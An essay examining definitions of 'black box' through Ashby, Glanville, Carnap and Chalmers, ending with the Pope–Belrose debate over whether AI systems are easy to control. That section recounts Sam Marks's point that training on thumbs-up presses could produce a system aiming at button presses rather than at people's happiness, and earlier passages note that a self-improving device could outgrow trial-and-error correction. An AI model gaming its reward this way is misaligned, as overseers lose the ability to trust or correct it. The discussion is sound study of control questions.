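Jonas and Kording consider some lower thresholds. One comes from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio and suggested that people understand a system when they can repair it. The test is appealingly practical, but a technician can repair a radio without understanding it, by swapping circuit boards until the sound comes back, and an astronomer who understands the sun very well could not repair it.

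Another test is whether somebody can describe a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for an artificial part to replace it. Such a description may help a patient who needs an implant, but as a test of understanding it is too easy. An engineer could swap the sealed 10-volt box for the 2-amp one without disturbing the rest of the circuit and still not know which of the two he had removed.

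Jonas and Kording's standard for the whole chip is better because it requires understanding how the parts work together. It doesn't require complete knowledge either. Textbooks mostly describe a processor in terms of registers and adders, not what individual transistors do. That is enough detail for somebody who wants to know how a processor computes, but not for somebody who wants to know why a particular chip overheats.

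Measuring understanding on a scale, instead of setting a threshold, still requires us to decide what to count. We could say that a system is 30% or 80% understood, and "grey box" already covers the middle, but the percentage depends on the parts we choose. Jonas and Kording knew how all the transistors were connected in the microprocessor they studied, so by that measure they understood it completely before they started. The figure would be close to zero if we counted the adders, registers and decoders whose workings their analyses explained.

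It may also be impossible to rank people by how much they understand. The reader of the subtraction program knows its steps but not its purpose. If a friend knows only its purpose, neither understands more than the other. We can say that one person understands more than another if she knows everything the other knows and more, but in many pairs neither person does.

Explanations also differ in how much of a system's behaviour they cover. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish local interpretation, which finds the parts of a single data point that affected the prediction, from global interpretation, which finds the features that matter in general. A bank may establish that its program refused one applicant because of a missed payment in March, without knowing how the program treats missed payments by other people.

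It seems best to decide what someone should be able to explain about a system before deciding how much understanding is enough. It is reasonably clear whether somebody can explain why the program refused this applicant, or how it treats missed payments in general, and she may be able to explain one but not the other. Her understanding then grows as she becomes able to answer more questions, so the idea of a scale is still partly right. Some cases will still be borderline, because an explanation can be vague or only partly correct.

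### Trusting a box without opening it

People can often judge whether a system is reliable without knowing how it works inside. Durán and Formanek defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which holds that scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can check its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the program and its results, checks that the results hold when the model is changed, the record of earlier successes and failures, and experts' knowledge.

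Testing alone can establish quite a lot. If a box gives a wrong answer with probability $p$ each time, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes $n$ of them without an error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A box that is wrong with probability $p = 0.003$ has about a 5% chance of passing $n = 1000$ randomly chosen tests. So if a box passes them all, it would be rather surprising if it were wrong more often than that. This assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones, which is false for a lamp that counts its presses and stays dark at the 1,001st.

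The tester also has to know the right answers, and sometimes nobody does. Doboszewski and Elder chose an especially hard case of this problem, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that very different images would fit them, so the algorithms that produce the images have to add assumptions, and nobody can check the results by observing a black hole up close. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could still trust an opaque machine-learning method where other methods provide independent checks, and they see little need to make the method itself explainable then.

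The checks must be independent. For some of the proposed methods, Doboszewski and Elder worry less about the opacity of the machine learning than about the simulations of hot gas it would depend on, because these are also opaque and may be biased. Two methods that rely on the same faulty simulation could agree and both be wrong.

Creel is less willing to give up on looking inside, partly because transparency helps people find errors. In one of her examples, which fits both views, cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. The differences led them to coding errors that nobody in the field had known about. They could tell from the outputs alone that something was wrong, but they had to examine how the programs did their calculations to fix it.

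A reliable system can remain a black box for a long time. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust it before then, even though it was a black box to all of them under definition 1.

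## Why do broad definitions make everything a black box?

After Vane's discovery in 1971, aspirin was no longer a black box under definition 1. It still was under definition 5, because nobody could yet say exactly how the drug blocks the enzyme it acts on. Chemists later worked that out, but other gaps remained. If the standard is full understanding, it is not clear that aspirin, or anything else, could ever stop being a black box.

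### How the definitions fit inside one another

Write $D_1$ for the set of things that definition 1 counts as black boxes, $D_2$ for those that definition 2 counts, and so on. The sign $\subseteq$ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Then

$$D_1 \subseteq D_2, \qquad D_3 \subseteq D_5, \qquad D_4 \subseteq D_5$$

Anything that is a black box under definition 3 is also one under definition 5, because the user cannot have more than all the information there is. If somebody with all of it would still have a gap in understanding, so would the user.

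Definitions 1 to 3 do not specify whose ignorance counts, and the ordering depends on it. A mechanic may understand a gearbox that her passenger does not. If definition 1 required only that somebody fails to understand the processing, the passenger's ignorance would make the gearbox a black box. Definition 5 concerns only the user, so the gearbox might not meet it if the mechanic were the user, and $D_1$ could lie partly outside $D_5$. The simplest remedy is to read definitions 1 and 2 as also referring to the user. Whatever meets definition 1 then also meets definition 5, since a user who doesn't understand the processing doesn't fully understand the thing.

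Definition 2 still causes some trouble, because the spring scale with a covered pan meets it. The user cannot see the load, but she may fully understand the scale. The scale meets definition 5 only if fully understanding it includes knowing what is on it, which would be an odd requirement.

### The argument from full understanding

The commenter warned that the later definitions would soon take in everything on earth. For definition 5, the reasoning behind the warning is probably something like this:

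1. A thing is a black box to its user if the user does not fully understand it.
2. To understand a thing fully, a person must know every element of it at every level of detail.
3. Nobody knows every element of any physical object at every level of detail.
4. Therefore every physical object is a black box to everyone who uses it.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Step 1 is definition 5. A definition can be unhelpful but not false, so rejecting step 1 means choosing a different definition.

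Step 3 is hard to deny. A steel bicycle weighing 10 kilograms contains about $10^{26}$ atoms, and nobody knows where each of them is. The step may hold for much smaller objects too. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory of the hydrogen atom, but it does not explain why the electron has the mass it has. Ranulph Glanville, in *Second Order Cybernetics*, recalls the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi's astonishment that a physicist cannot say exactly where just two electrons will be at any one time, though if electrons have no exact position, this may not be a case of ignorance. A finished physics might make step 3 false for a few very simple things, but the step would still be true of bicycles.

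The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2, which is doubtful. A chess player can fully understand the rules without knowing what the pieces are made of. A watchmaker who can make every part of a watch and explain what each one does fully understands how the watch works, in the ordinary sense, even if she can't say why steel is springy. Under step 2 she doesn't, simply because there is always a lower level left to explain. The commenter wrote "fully" in capitals, so they may have meant this stricter sense, but no one else has to adopt it.

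Even somebody who accepts step 2 does not have to conclude that *everything* is a black box, because the argument covers only physical objects. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster invented a small abstract machine with two internal states, I and II, which Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, describes. It has four inputs, but two of them, U and S, already make a complete machine:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
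|---|---|---|---|
| I | U | 1 | I |
| I | S | 1 | II |
| II | U | 0 | II |
| II | S | 0 | I |

The machine consists entirely of these four rows. It has no physical parts, because von Foerster used "machine" to mean a set of well-defined functional properties, not an assembly of cogwheels. The machine has only one level, so a reader who has learned the table knows every element and can predict everything the machine will do. S switches the state and U leaves it unchanged, so if the machine starts in state I, the output is 1 after an even number of S's and 0 after an odd number.

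Von Foerster used his machine to make almost the opposite point. An experimenter who has not seen the table enters S and gets 1, then enters S again and gets 0. Von Foerster called machines like this "non-trivial", and Nizami holds that only non-trivial machines are true Black Boxes. The two points do not conflict as long as one specifies the user, because the machine is a black box to the experimenter but not to the reader who has the table.

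Not all abstract objects are so easy to exclude. A program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, is only a few lines long, but mathematicians have tried for decades without success to prove that it reaches 1 from every positive whole number. If full understanding includes knowing all the consequences, even the program's author, who knows every line, may lack it. If an engineer builds the two-state machine from a switch and a lamp, step 3 applies to the physical machine.

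### The bicycle and its atoms

Ashby wrote in 1956 that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes". He included even the bicycle, arguing that we delude ourselves if we think we can see every connecting link. The ultimate links between the pedal and the wheel are the forces that hold the particles of metal together, which we cannot see. A child can become a competent rider knowing only that pressing on the pedals makes the wheels go round.

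The bicycle example is weaker than it seems, because materials scientists know a good deal about the forces between atoms even though nobody sees them, much as the engineer with the warm case knew which circuit it contained. The example fits Fields's definition, which concerns what observers can observe, better than definition 1, which concerns what they understand. A child can ride a bicycle well without understanding it, but other people may still understand it.

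Ashby probably didn't hold definition 5, although a single gap in our knowledge at the lowest level seems enough to make his bicycle a Black Box. On the next page of his book, he considers how well someone can predict the behaviour of a whole from knowledge of its parts, and he describes the case of complete knowledge as that of "the Black Box whose canonical representation is known". He means complete knowledge of how the box responds, not of what it contains. Still, he is unlikely to have chosen a black box as his example of complete knowledge if he thought of black boxes as things we incompletely understand.

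Ashby uses the amino acids in a bacterium as an example. None of them can reproduce itself, but the bacterium can, and people sometimes call this an "emergent" property that nobody could have predicted from the parts. Ashby replies that such people have asked very little about the parts, perhaps only whether each can reproduce itself. Treating an amino acid as a Black Box would be "far more searching", because the experimenter would have to try every combination of electrical and mechanical forces that can affect the molecule and record every state it can be in. If she knew this about each molecule, and knew how they connect, she could predict that the whole would reproduce itself. In this example, a Black Box is a part that somebody has studied thoroughly, rather than one that is poorly understood.

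Ashby's universal claim makes better sense as a thesis about method. He describes Black Box theory as the theory of real objects when we attend to "what information comes from the object, and how it is obtained". Calling a bicycle a Black Box then means that whatever anybody knows about it came from acting on it and observing what happened. This applies even to someone who takes the bicycle apart, because removing the chain cover is another input and the sight of the chain is another output. Such a thesis can be true of every object, and Ashby did not need it to distinguish one kind of object from another. It becomes a problem when people take his sentence out of the chapter and use it as a definition.

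### Boxes that nobody can open

Glanville, a professor of design who developed Ashby's ideas, took the universal claim further. Suppose we find an object that stays at the same warm temperature however cold its surroundings are. We do not know why, so we invoke a Black Box and propose that it contains a heater and a switch. According to Glanville, we have made up this mechanism to explain our dealings with the object, although it might happen to match what is there. He adds that nobody can "whiten" a Black Box, because the definition excludes looking inside.

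If every observation needs a further explanation, no discovery could count against Glanville's claim that all boxes are black. A heating engineer might unscrew the cover and find a heater and a switch exactly where we said they would be. Glanville could reply that she has only made further observations, which also need explaining. That is fair, but it changes the meaning of "open". In the ordinary sense, she has opened the object and learned something new about it. A definition that calls the object a black box both before and after she opens it will not help her decide which cover to unscrew next.

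Nizami explains that the two black boxes in the title of Glanville (1982), *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, are the original box and its observer. Whatever comes out of the box goes into the observer, and whatever the observer does goes into the box, so each can treat the other as a black box. The title seems to say instead that every white box contains further black boxes, and people sometimes attribute that view to Glanville.

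A psychiatrist and a patient may come to understand each other in this way over months of conversation. The receptionist, who sees the patient go in looking worried and come out looking cheerful, still doesn't know what happens in between. This is roughly what Glanville means by saying that a system can seem white from within and remain black on the outside.

The idea of boxes within boxes appears later in Glanville's abstract *Darkening the Black Box* (2009), where each Black Box is "potentially made up of a recursion of Black Boxes (and observers)". This means that a box may contain others, not that it always does, and here too the layers include observers as well as parts. Nizami argues for something close to the reverse, that at the core of any Black Box there are two or more white ones. The two-state machine combines two fixed tables, one that gives the output and one that gives the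 next state, and each table is a white box because it is predictable on its own. His conclusion assumes that every Black Box is such a machine, which is a large assumption in the case of the mind.

Glanville also calls whitening an illusion because a box's consistent behaviour in the past does not guarantee consistent behaviour in the future. This is the worry about the 1,001st press, and it applies equally to things we have taken apart. A locksmith may be wrong about what a lock will do tomorrow even if she has its pieces on the bench. One could accept the universal claim as a sensible reminder that anybody may be mistaken about anything, but it applies equally to every object, so it gives nobody a reason to check one before another.

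In the 1982 paper, a box is white when an observer *believes* he knows what is going on inside. The bicycle would then be a white box to someone who confidently but wrongly draws the chain around both wheels, and a black box to an engineer who doubts he understands what its atoms are doing.

### Six cases

The table below applies all five definitions to the commenter's examples, Ashby's bicycle and the two-state machine. Definitions 1 and 2 concern what the user doesn't know, and an input or output is known if she knows it for the set she has chosen to watch. For definition 4, a user understands a thing if she can explain in general terms how it works. Definitions 3 and 5 use the demanding standard from step 2.

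| Thing | User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | A mechanic who repairs bicycles | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car | A driver who knows nothing about engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TCP/IP, as a set of rules | Somebody browsing the web who has never read the rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Population of neurons | An experimenter who stimulates and records them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
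| Human mind | A psychologist who is testing a volunteer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-state machine | A reader who has learned its table | No | No | No | No | No |

The mechanic's bicycle is the most awkward entry. Under definition 5, it is a black box like the human mind, even though the mechanic can take it apart, say what every piece does and put it back together.

The answers would change with different users. If the driver trains as a mechanic and the person browsing the web studies the rules of TCP/IP, only the neurons and the mind are still black boxes under definitions 1 and 4, which is close to what most people would say. Under definition 5, TCP/IP is no longer a black box, since a specialist can know all of a published set of rules, but the bicycle and the car still are, whoever is using them.

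Definition 3 may be broader than the commenter expected because of the word "completely". It ignores whether a particular user understands the thing, so it excludes TCP/IP. But it still includes the bicycle and the car, because nobody understands them completely if that means down to the atoms. Under a more ordinary standard, such as being able to explain how the thing works, the definition would cover only the neurons and the mind.

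The bicycle and TCP/IP also show that definitions 3 and 4 only partly overlap. The mechanic's bicycle meets definition 3 but not 4, while TCP/IP meets definition 4 but not 3 for someone who has never studied it.

### A label that fits everything

Suppose a technician has 100 devices on a shelf. He picks one at random, and a colleague tells him whether it is a black box. If half of the devices are, he learns as much as he would from hearing the result of a fair coin toss, and mathematicians call that amount of information one bit. More generally, if a proportion $p$ of the devices are black boxes, the average amount he learns is the entropy of the answer:

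$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

If nine tenths of the devices are black boxes, this comes to

$$H(0.9) = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

He expects to hear "yes" nine times in ten, so that answer gives him only 0.152 bits of information, while the rarer "no" would give him more than 3 bits.

| Share of devices that are black boxes | Average information in the answer |
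|---|---|
| One half | 1 bit |
| Nine tenths | 0.47 bits |
| Ninety-nine hundredths | 0.08 bits |
| All | 0 bits |

Entropy does not measure how much an answer matters. If one bottle in a thousand contains poison, a label on each bottle saying whether it does carries only about 0.01 bits on average, yet the technician would find it very useful. But an answer with exactly zero entropy is useless to him, because he could have given it without looking at the device. If definition 5 covers every physical object, calling a device a black box is such an answer, since every device on the shelf is one to him, to his colleague and to the people who made it.

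The term "black box" was once narrower. *All Boxes Are Black* (a 2020 essay) describes black boxes as originally products of secrecy, which let people use a device without revealing its components to military or commercial competitors. According to the essay, the term then widened to cover anything that produces behaviour while discouraging investigation of where the behaviour comes from. The narrower meaning is more informative to an engineer, because hearing that a part is secret tells her she will have to ask the manufacturer, whereas she could have guessed that some of it is beyond her understanding.

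### Which elements are relevant?

The obvious way to resist step 2 is to require knowledge of only the relevant elements, as Humphreys's definition of opacity does. The positions of individual atoms usually don't affect how a bicycle carries its rider, so a mechanic can know everything relevant without knowing them.

Ashby thinks all real objects are Black Boxes, but he advises anyone who faces a very large system to study only the detail they need. A bridge-builder treats girders and blocks as his units because he would never finish if he tried to account for every atom. An astronomer with a cluster of 20,000 stars may say she wants to know what it will do. If somebody gave her many volumes of figures showing the path of every star, she would realise she had wanted something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc.

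It is also possible to know part of a system completely without knowing the rest. Nobody knows the product of every pair of whole numbers, but anyone can learn that the product is odd when both numbers are odd and even otherwise. This rule covers every pair, while a list of a few products, such as 2 × 4 = 8, covers only the pairs on it.

Ashby has a way of testing whether it is safe to ignore a detail. He takes a machine with five states, in which each state always leads to the same next one:

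| State now | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | e | b | a | b | e |

One observer cannot tell state a from d, or b from e, so she sees three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). From K the machine always goes to M, from L it always goes to K, and from M it stays at M. She has lost two distinctions but can still predict everything at her level of detail. Another observer sees only two states, P (a, b or c) and Q (d or e). From P the machine sometimes goes to Q and sometimes stays at P, so his predictions fail because he has ignored a relevant distinction.

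In this sense a detail is irrelevant if ignoring it never spoils the predictions somebody wants to make. Two bicycles that differ only in the positions of particular atoms will respond alike to a push on the pedals. So will two that differ by a tiny crack in the frame, until the cracked frame snaps. The crack is therefore irrelevant to predicting how pushing the pedals turns the wheel, but relevant to predicting whether the bicycle is safe to ride downhill. An observer can check relevance with this test, though an explanation may need more detail than a prediction does.

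The bicycle example also shows how the universality argument can come back. Humphreys's definition refers to the relevant elements of a process without tying them to a particular question. Only a few elements are relevant to how the pedals drive the wheel. But explaining everything the bicycle does includes explaining its rust, creaks and cracks, and a full account of cracks has to include the forces between atoms. For that broader question, knowing all the relevant elements is almost as demanding as knowing all the elements.

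Durán and Formanek run into this difficulty with their "hello world" program. They say it is transparent to a person who knows the computer's basic logical circuits. By that standard, it is opaque to the many programmers who don't know the circuits, although most of them would say they understand it. Durán and Formanek also give no reason for stopping at the circuits, when the circuits are made of transistors and transistors depend on how electrons move through silicon.

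A likely answer is that the circuits help to justify the result and the electrons normally don't, because the transistors do the same job however they work. But a programmer could say the same about the circuits. Durán and Formanek mention work by Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute on "information hiding", in which software designers deliberately conceal details that are essential at a lower level but not at the level of design. Durán and Formanek treat this as a source of unavoidable opacity, because the programmer can no longer relate her program to what physically happens in the machine. Colburn and Shute's description suggests that she is missing nothing relevant to designing the program. Which view applies depends on whether the question is about the program's design or the machine that runs it.

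Studying a system at a lower level does not always help explain it. According to Ashby, chemists searched for years for what makes a rubber molecule contract, but a single molecule, stretched and released, does not contract. A piece of rubber shortens because its many molecules jostle one another out of line, as people on a crowded beach would push a straight rope into curves and bring its ends closer together. Nobody could have found this explanation by studying one molecule more closely, because it depends on how the molecules interact.

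Another reply is that opacity comes in degrees, a view San Pedro (2020) defends for computer simulations in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Every physical object might then be opaque to some extent without this being a problem, and people could still say that the mind is much more opaque than a bicycle. But the comparison depends on which parts one counts, as it did for the microprocessor. If every atom counts equally, a mechanic who knows 10,000 facts about a bicycle knows about one part in $10^{22}$ of it, so the bicycle is almost as opaque to her as a brain.

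In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) thinks that Humphreys's definition and the one by Durán and Formanek are too narrow. Simulations involve too many computations for anyone to check by hand, but he thinks we might mean more than this when we call them opaque. He starts from the idea that a method is opaque if it is disposed to resist knowledge and understanding. A disposition can exist even when nobody is testing it, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

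This idea, extended from methods to objects, separates two cases that definition 5 treats as the same. A person who has never looked closely at a bicycle may be unable to draw one, but can see how the chain drives the wheel within a few minutes, so the bicycle hardly resists understanding. A population of neurons resists understanding even when a skilled experimenter has worked on it for years. But every physical object resists understanding if a person wants to know all of its atoms. So Beisbart's starting point avoids the conclusion that everything is a black box only if one first says what kind of understanding a person wants.

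Even when the question is fixed, a person may know every relevant element but be unable to show it, because something she has never heard of might turn out to be relevant, as vitamins did for the people who fed laboratory rats.

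## Which definition should one use, and when is the term better replaced?

Two people who disagree about whether a bicycle is a black box can agree on a definition, or they can drop the term and describe what they mean. In the 2007 thread, the commenter who listed the five definitions asked how to use the term most usefully, and one reply proposed doing without it.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

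The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one. Zoologists did this with "fish", a word that used to cover whales. An explication can't be true or false, but it can be better or worse, and Carnap gave four criteria for judging it:

- **Similarity:** the new concept should cover mostly the same cases as the old one.
- **Exactness:** the rules for using it should be clear.
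- **Fruitfulness:** it should help people to state general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Definitions 2 and 5 depart from ordinary use, because definition 2 includes the covered spring scale and definition 5 includes the mechanic's bicycle. Definition 3 can also include the bicycle, and it excludes a secret scoring rule that its maker understands, although people often call such a rule a black box. Definition 4 is closer to ordinary use, but because it doesn't mention inputs or outputs, it makes a Finnish poem a black box to anyone who can't read Finnish. Definition 1 fits best, as long as "known" means known for a chosen set of inputs and outputs.

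Exactness is, surprisingly, a reason to prefer definition 5. Under that definition, one gap in the user's understanding is enough to make something a black box, so there are hardly any borderline cases. Definition 1 is vaguer because it doesn't specify whose understanding matters or how much of it.

Definition 1 is much more fruitful than the others. Moore's theorem and the two circuits with the same voltage both concern an observer who has a record of inputs and outputs and wants to know what is inside. The black boxes of definition 4 are hard to generalize about, because a poem, a gearbox and a tax form may have nothing in common except that somebody doesn't understand them. Definition 5 covers all physical objects, so nobody would need the term "black box" to make a general statement about them. Definition 4 is probably the simplest of the five, but Carnap gave simplicity the least weight.

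Definition 1 therefore seems the best choice for most purposes, though it needs to be more exact, even if that makes it longer. One could say that a system is a black box to a person, for a given question, if she knows the inputs and outputs she has chosen to watch but cannot explain how the system turns the inputs into the outputs well enough to answer the question.

Somebody with an unusual purpose may still prefer another definition. The writer of an instruction manual cares about whatever its readers don't understand, so definition 4 would suit her. A research funder may want a list of things that no expert can explain, which is close to definition 3 but with a more ordinary standard of understanding.

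### Dropping the term

Suppose a tree falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Yudkowsky, in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), suggests forbidding both of them to use the word "sound". Albert then has to say the tree generates acoustic vibrations, and Barry that it generates no auditory experiences, and they can both be right. The ban also covers synonyms, as *Rationalist Taboo*, a reference page on the technique, explains. Otherwise Albert could say "noise" and the argument would continue.

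The philosopher David Chalmers describes a more careful version of the technique in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. He takes an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree about how both of them moved may still argue about whether the man went round the squirrel, and that dispute is verbal. But if they agree that he went round some animal and disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence is not verbal. So to tell whether a dispute is verbal, one has to know what the two sides already agree about as well as which sentence they dispute.

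Chalmers calls his technique the method of elimination. Let $S$ be the sentence in dispute and $T$ the suspect term.

1. Bar the use of $T$.
2. Look for a sentence $S'$ without $T$ that the two sides disagree about, where their disagreement is not verbal and is part of the dispute over $S$.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or there is at least a real dispute close by. If there isn't, the dispute was wholly verbal, with one exception.

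To test whether the disagreement over $S'$ is part of the original dispute, Chalmers suggests imagining that the two sides have resolved it. If they are reasonable, agreeing that $S'$ is true should lead them to agree that $S$ is true, and agreeing that $S'$ is false should lead them to agree that $S$ is false. This must not happen just because they have settled what $T$ means. For example, two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition. Settling the question about tradition might settle their argument about Pluto, but only by settling how to use the word "planet".

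The exception is when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral term in a language, its speakers could not state their moral disagreements without it, even though the disagreements might be real. This is unlikely to happen with "black box", because English has many other words for what people know and don't know about a system.

When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers recommends numbering the rival meanings and asking whether they still disagree. Using the five definitions, two people who disagree about whether the mechanic's bicycle is a black box may find that they both accept that it is a black box₅ and not a black box₁. If they have no further disagreement about bicycles, their dispute was verbal.

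### What the commenters disagreed about

Under Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter called Eric objected to the Outcome Pump. He thought it contrary to experience that people would develop "black box" technology, by which he meant technology whose effects the user cannot foresee or accurately control. He argued that people design a device for a purpose and keep improving it until users know how to get the effect they want. Somebody asked whether he had ever been a programmer, and said that technology becomes more like a black box as it gets more complex. Someone later said that a personal computer, with its programs and the network it uses, is too large for one person to understand.

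Restated without the term "black box", Eric's claim is that people don't develop devices whose effects the user can't foresee or control, and his critics' claim is that some devices are too large for one person to understand. Both could be true, since a driver usually gets the results she expects from a car that no one person fully understands. To that extent, the dispute was about what "black box" means.

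They also disagreed about whether testing and redesign remove dangerous surprises before a device reaches its users. Eric thought market forces would ensure this, because no customer would pay for an Outcome Pump that might destroy his surroundings and his family. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could bring about a more powerful one, and so on. Trial and error would then not be enough, because what worked while the device was weaker than its user might fail once it was stronger. Another commenter added that errors with dangerous technologies, such as explosives, often kill people.

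Chalmers's test suggests that this disagreement was only part of the dispute. If everyone came to agree that testing removes the dangerous surprises, Eric would say he was right, but his critics could still call the computer a black box because it would still be too large for one person to understand.

Another argument in the thread, about a knife, seems to be entirely about the meaning of "black box". One person asked whether anyone can predict when a given knife will shatter, and concluded that most objects are black boxes. Another replied that materials science can provide an estimate, and that not knowing specific things about an object doesn't make it a black box. Without the term, they could agree that the person using the knife doesn't know when it will break and that an engineer could estimate it.

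The person who proposed dropping the term in a reply also tried to restate the point behind it, writing that we sometimes use a tool expecting one result and get a completely different one, which we can often explain afterwards and might even have predicted. This describes the Outcome Pump well but leaves out the size of the system and the user's control over it, and Eric could probably have accepted it without changing his mind. People who drop a term should check that the replacement still covers what they were arguing about.

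### Are AI systems white boxes?

The 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, says that AI systems are white boxes while human brains are black boxes. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, objected that having a network's weights falls far short of understanding what is going on inside it. In the comments under Soares (2023), *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope replied that Soares had completely misunderstood. He said the claim was about "whitebox optimization", which works even for somebody who has no idea how the system functions internally, and had almost nothing to do with understanding the network.

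A very small network shows what Pope meant. Suppose its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where the inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ and both weights are 1, so that $y = 4$. The developer wants the output to be 2. She measures the error as $E = (y-2)^2$, and because she has the formula, she can calculate how fast the error changes with each weight:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = 2(y-2)x_1 = 4 \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = 2(y-2)x_2 = 12$$

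The second weight has three times as much effect, so she changes it three times as much. If she lowers each weight by a twentieth of the corresponding figure, the weights become 0.8 and 0.4, and the output is $0.8 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2$. She does not need to know what either weight is for. Someone who could only change the weights and watch the error would have to try each weight separately, which is easy with two weights but not with a billion.

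Pope and Belrose argue that nobody can adjust a human brain in this way, so parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Pope was therefore making a claim about what developers can do with their access to a network, but Soares took it as a claim about what they understand.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes got tired of this argument and asked everyone to stop using both terms. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) offers two statements that use neither term and that he hopes both sides can accept. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain in a satisfying, intuitive way why it doesn't say "banana", but if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably find out why fairly quickly. The second is that developers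 can view all of a language model's weights and adjust them by calculation, while even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time.

In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Kaj Sotala disagreed with the statement about decades. He guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory, and tools for answering such questions, in less than ten years. This disagreement about the future of research was hard to see while people were arguing about whether the term "black box" applied.

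Belrose and her critics also still disagreed about how much control the access gives, a question they can discuss without the term "black box". Belrose thought that adjusting the weights directly would keep many kinds of AI under control, including kinds quite unlike today's language models. Sam Marks, in the same discussion, agreed that the access is an advantage but doubted that it is enough. Suppose people press a thumbs-up button whenever a system's answer makes them happy, and developers adjust the weights to get more presses. If happiness and presses always go together during training, the developers can't tell whether they have built a system that aims to make people happy or one that aims to get the button pressed.

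### Are people black boxes too?

Critics of secret or complicated algorithms often call them black boxes and contrast them with humans, who can at least explain themselves. Pope and Belrose do the opposite, treating the brain as a black box and the program as a white box. The method of elimination also helps when the term is used in these opposite ways.

A bank might have a program decide some loans and an officer decide the others. The bank can look at every number in the program, but not at every cell in the officer's brain. It can also run the program twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's age, and compare the results. It can't do this with the officer, because she will remember the first application. Pope and Belrose mention this advantage over experiments in psychology. If the bank wants to know whether age affects its decisions, it will probably learn more from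 the program than from the officer.

The officer can answer questions in ordinary language. If she says an applicant's income was too low, he can show her a payslip she overlooked, and she may change her mind. But she may sincerely cite income when she was really put off by the applicant's manner, and nobody could discover this by examining her stated reasons alone.

So asking which of them is more opaque in general isn't very useful. An applicant who wants a conversation is better off with the officer, while somebody looking for bias across 10,000 decisions is better off with the program. People who agree on this might still disagree about whether the bank should have to explain the program's decisions more fully than the officer's. That disagreement is about what is fair to demand, and more knowledge of brains or programs would not settle it. One reason for a stricter rule for the program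 is that a mistake in it could affect every applicant, while the officer's mistakes affect only the people she deals with.

### A sentence to use instead

Someone who wants to avoid the term can say who does not know which element of what system, at what time, for what reason and for what purpose. For COMPAS, the scoring algorithm that US courts use, the sentence might be:

At sentencing, the defendant does not know how COMPAS calculates his score because the software's owner keeps the calculation secret. To challenge the score, he needs to know how it is calculated.

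For the commenter's neurons, it might be:

> The experimenter needs to know which signals the neurons receive from other cells before she can predict the response. She does not know this during the recording because her electrodes reach only some of those cells.

These sentences are long, but each suggests a remedy. The defendant needs the owner to disclose something, and the experimenter needs better electrodes. If she also doesn't know how the neurons turn their signals into a response, she needs a separate sentence to say so.

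Naming the unknown element takes some care, because "we don't know how the network works" could mean two things. Doboszewski and Elder report Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing why a neural network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training gave its weights the values they have.

The sentence does not suit people who deliberately ignore the inside of a system. As Doboszewski and Elder mention, Helen Meskhidze, who studies machine learning in cosmology, treats this as a method, not a kind of opacity. A cosmologist who uses this method could instead say which details she is leaving out and why she can do without them.

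### Does the image of a box mislead?

Some critics object to the image of a sealed box as well as to the term's ambiguity. Longo and Kudina cite several of them. Taina Bucher, who studies digital media, writes that the metaphor turns an algorithm into an "epistemological problem". The anthropologist Nick Seaver points out that people who call for opening the box assume there is a "true" algorithm hidden inside, and that a mathematician and an ethnographer would study an algorithm quite differently.

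Longo and Kudina add that the metaphor makes an algorithm look like a self-contained thing, separate from the people and institutions that develop and use it. They think this leads people to search the code for political meaning that isn't there. They compare the mistake to one described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building.

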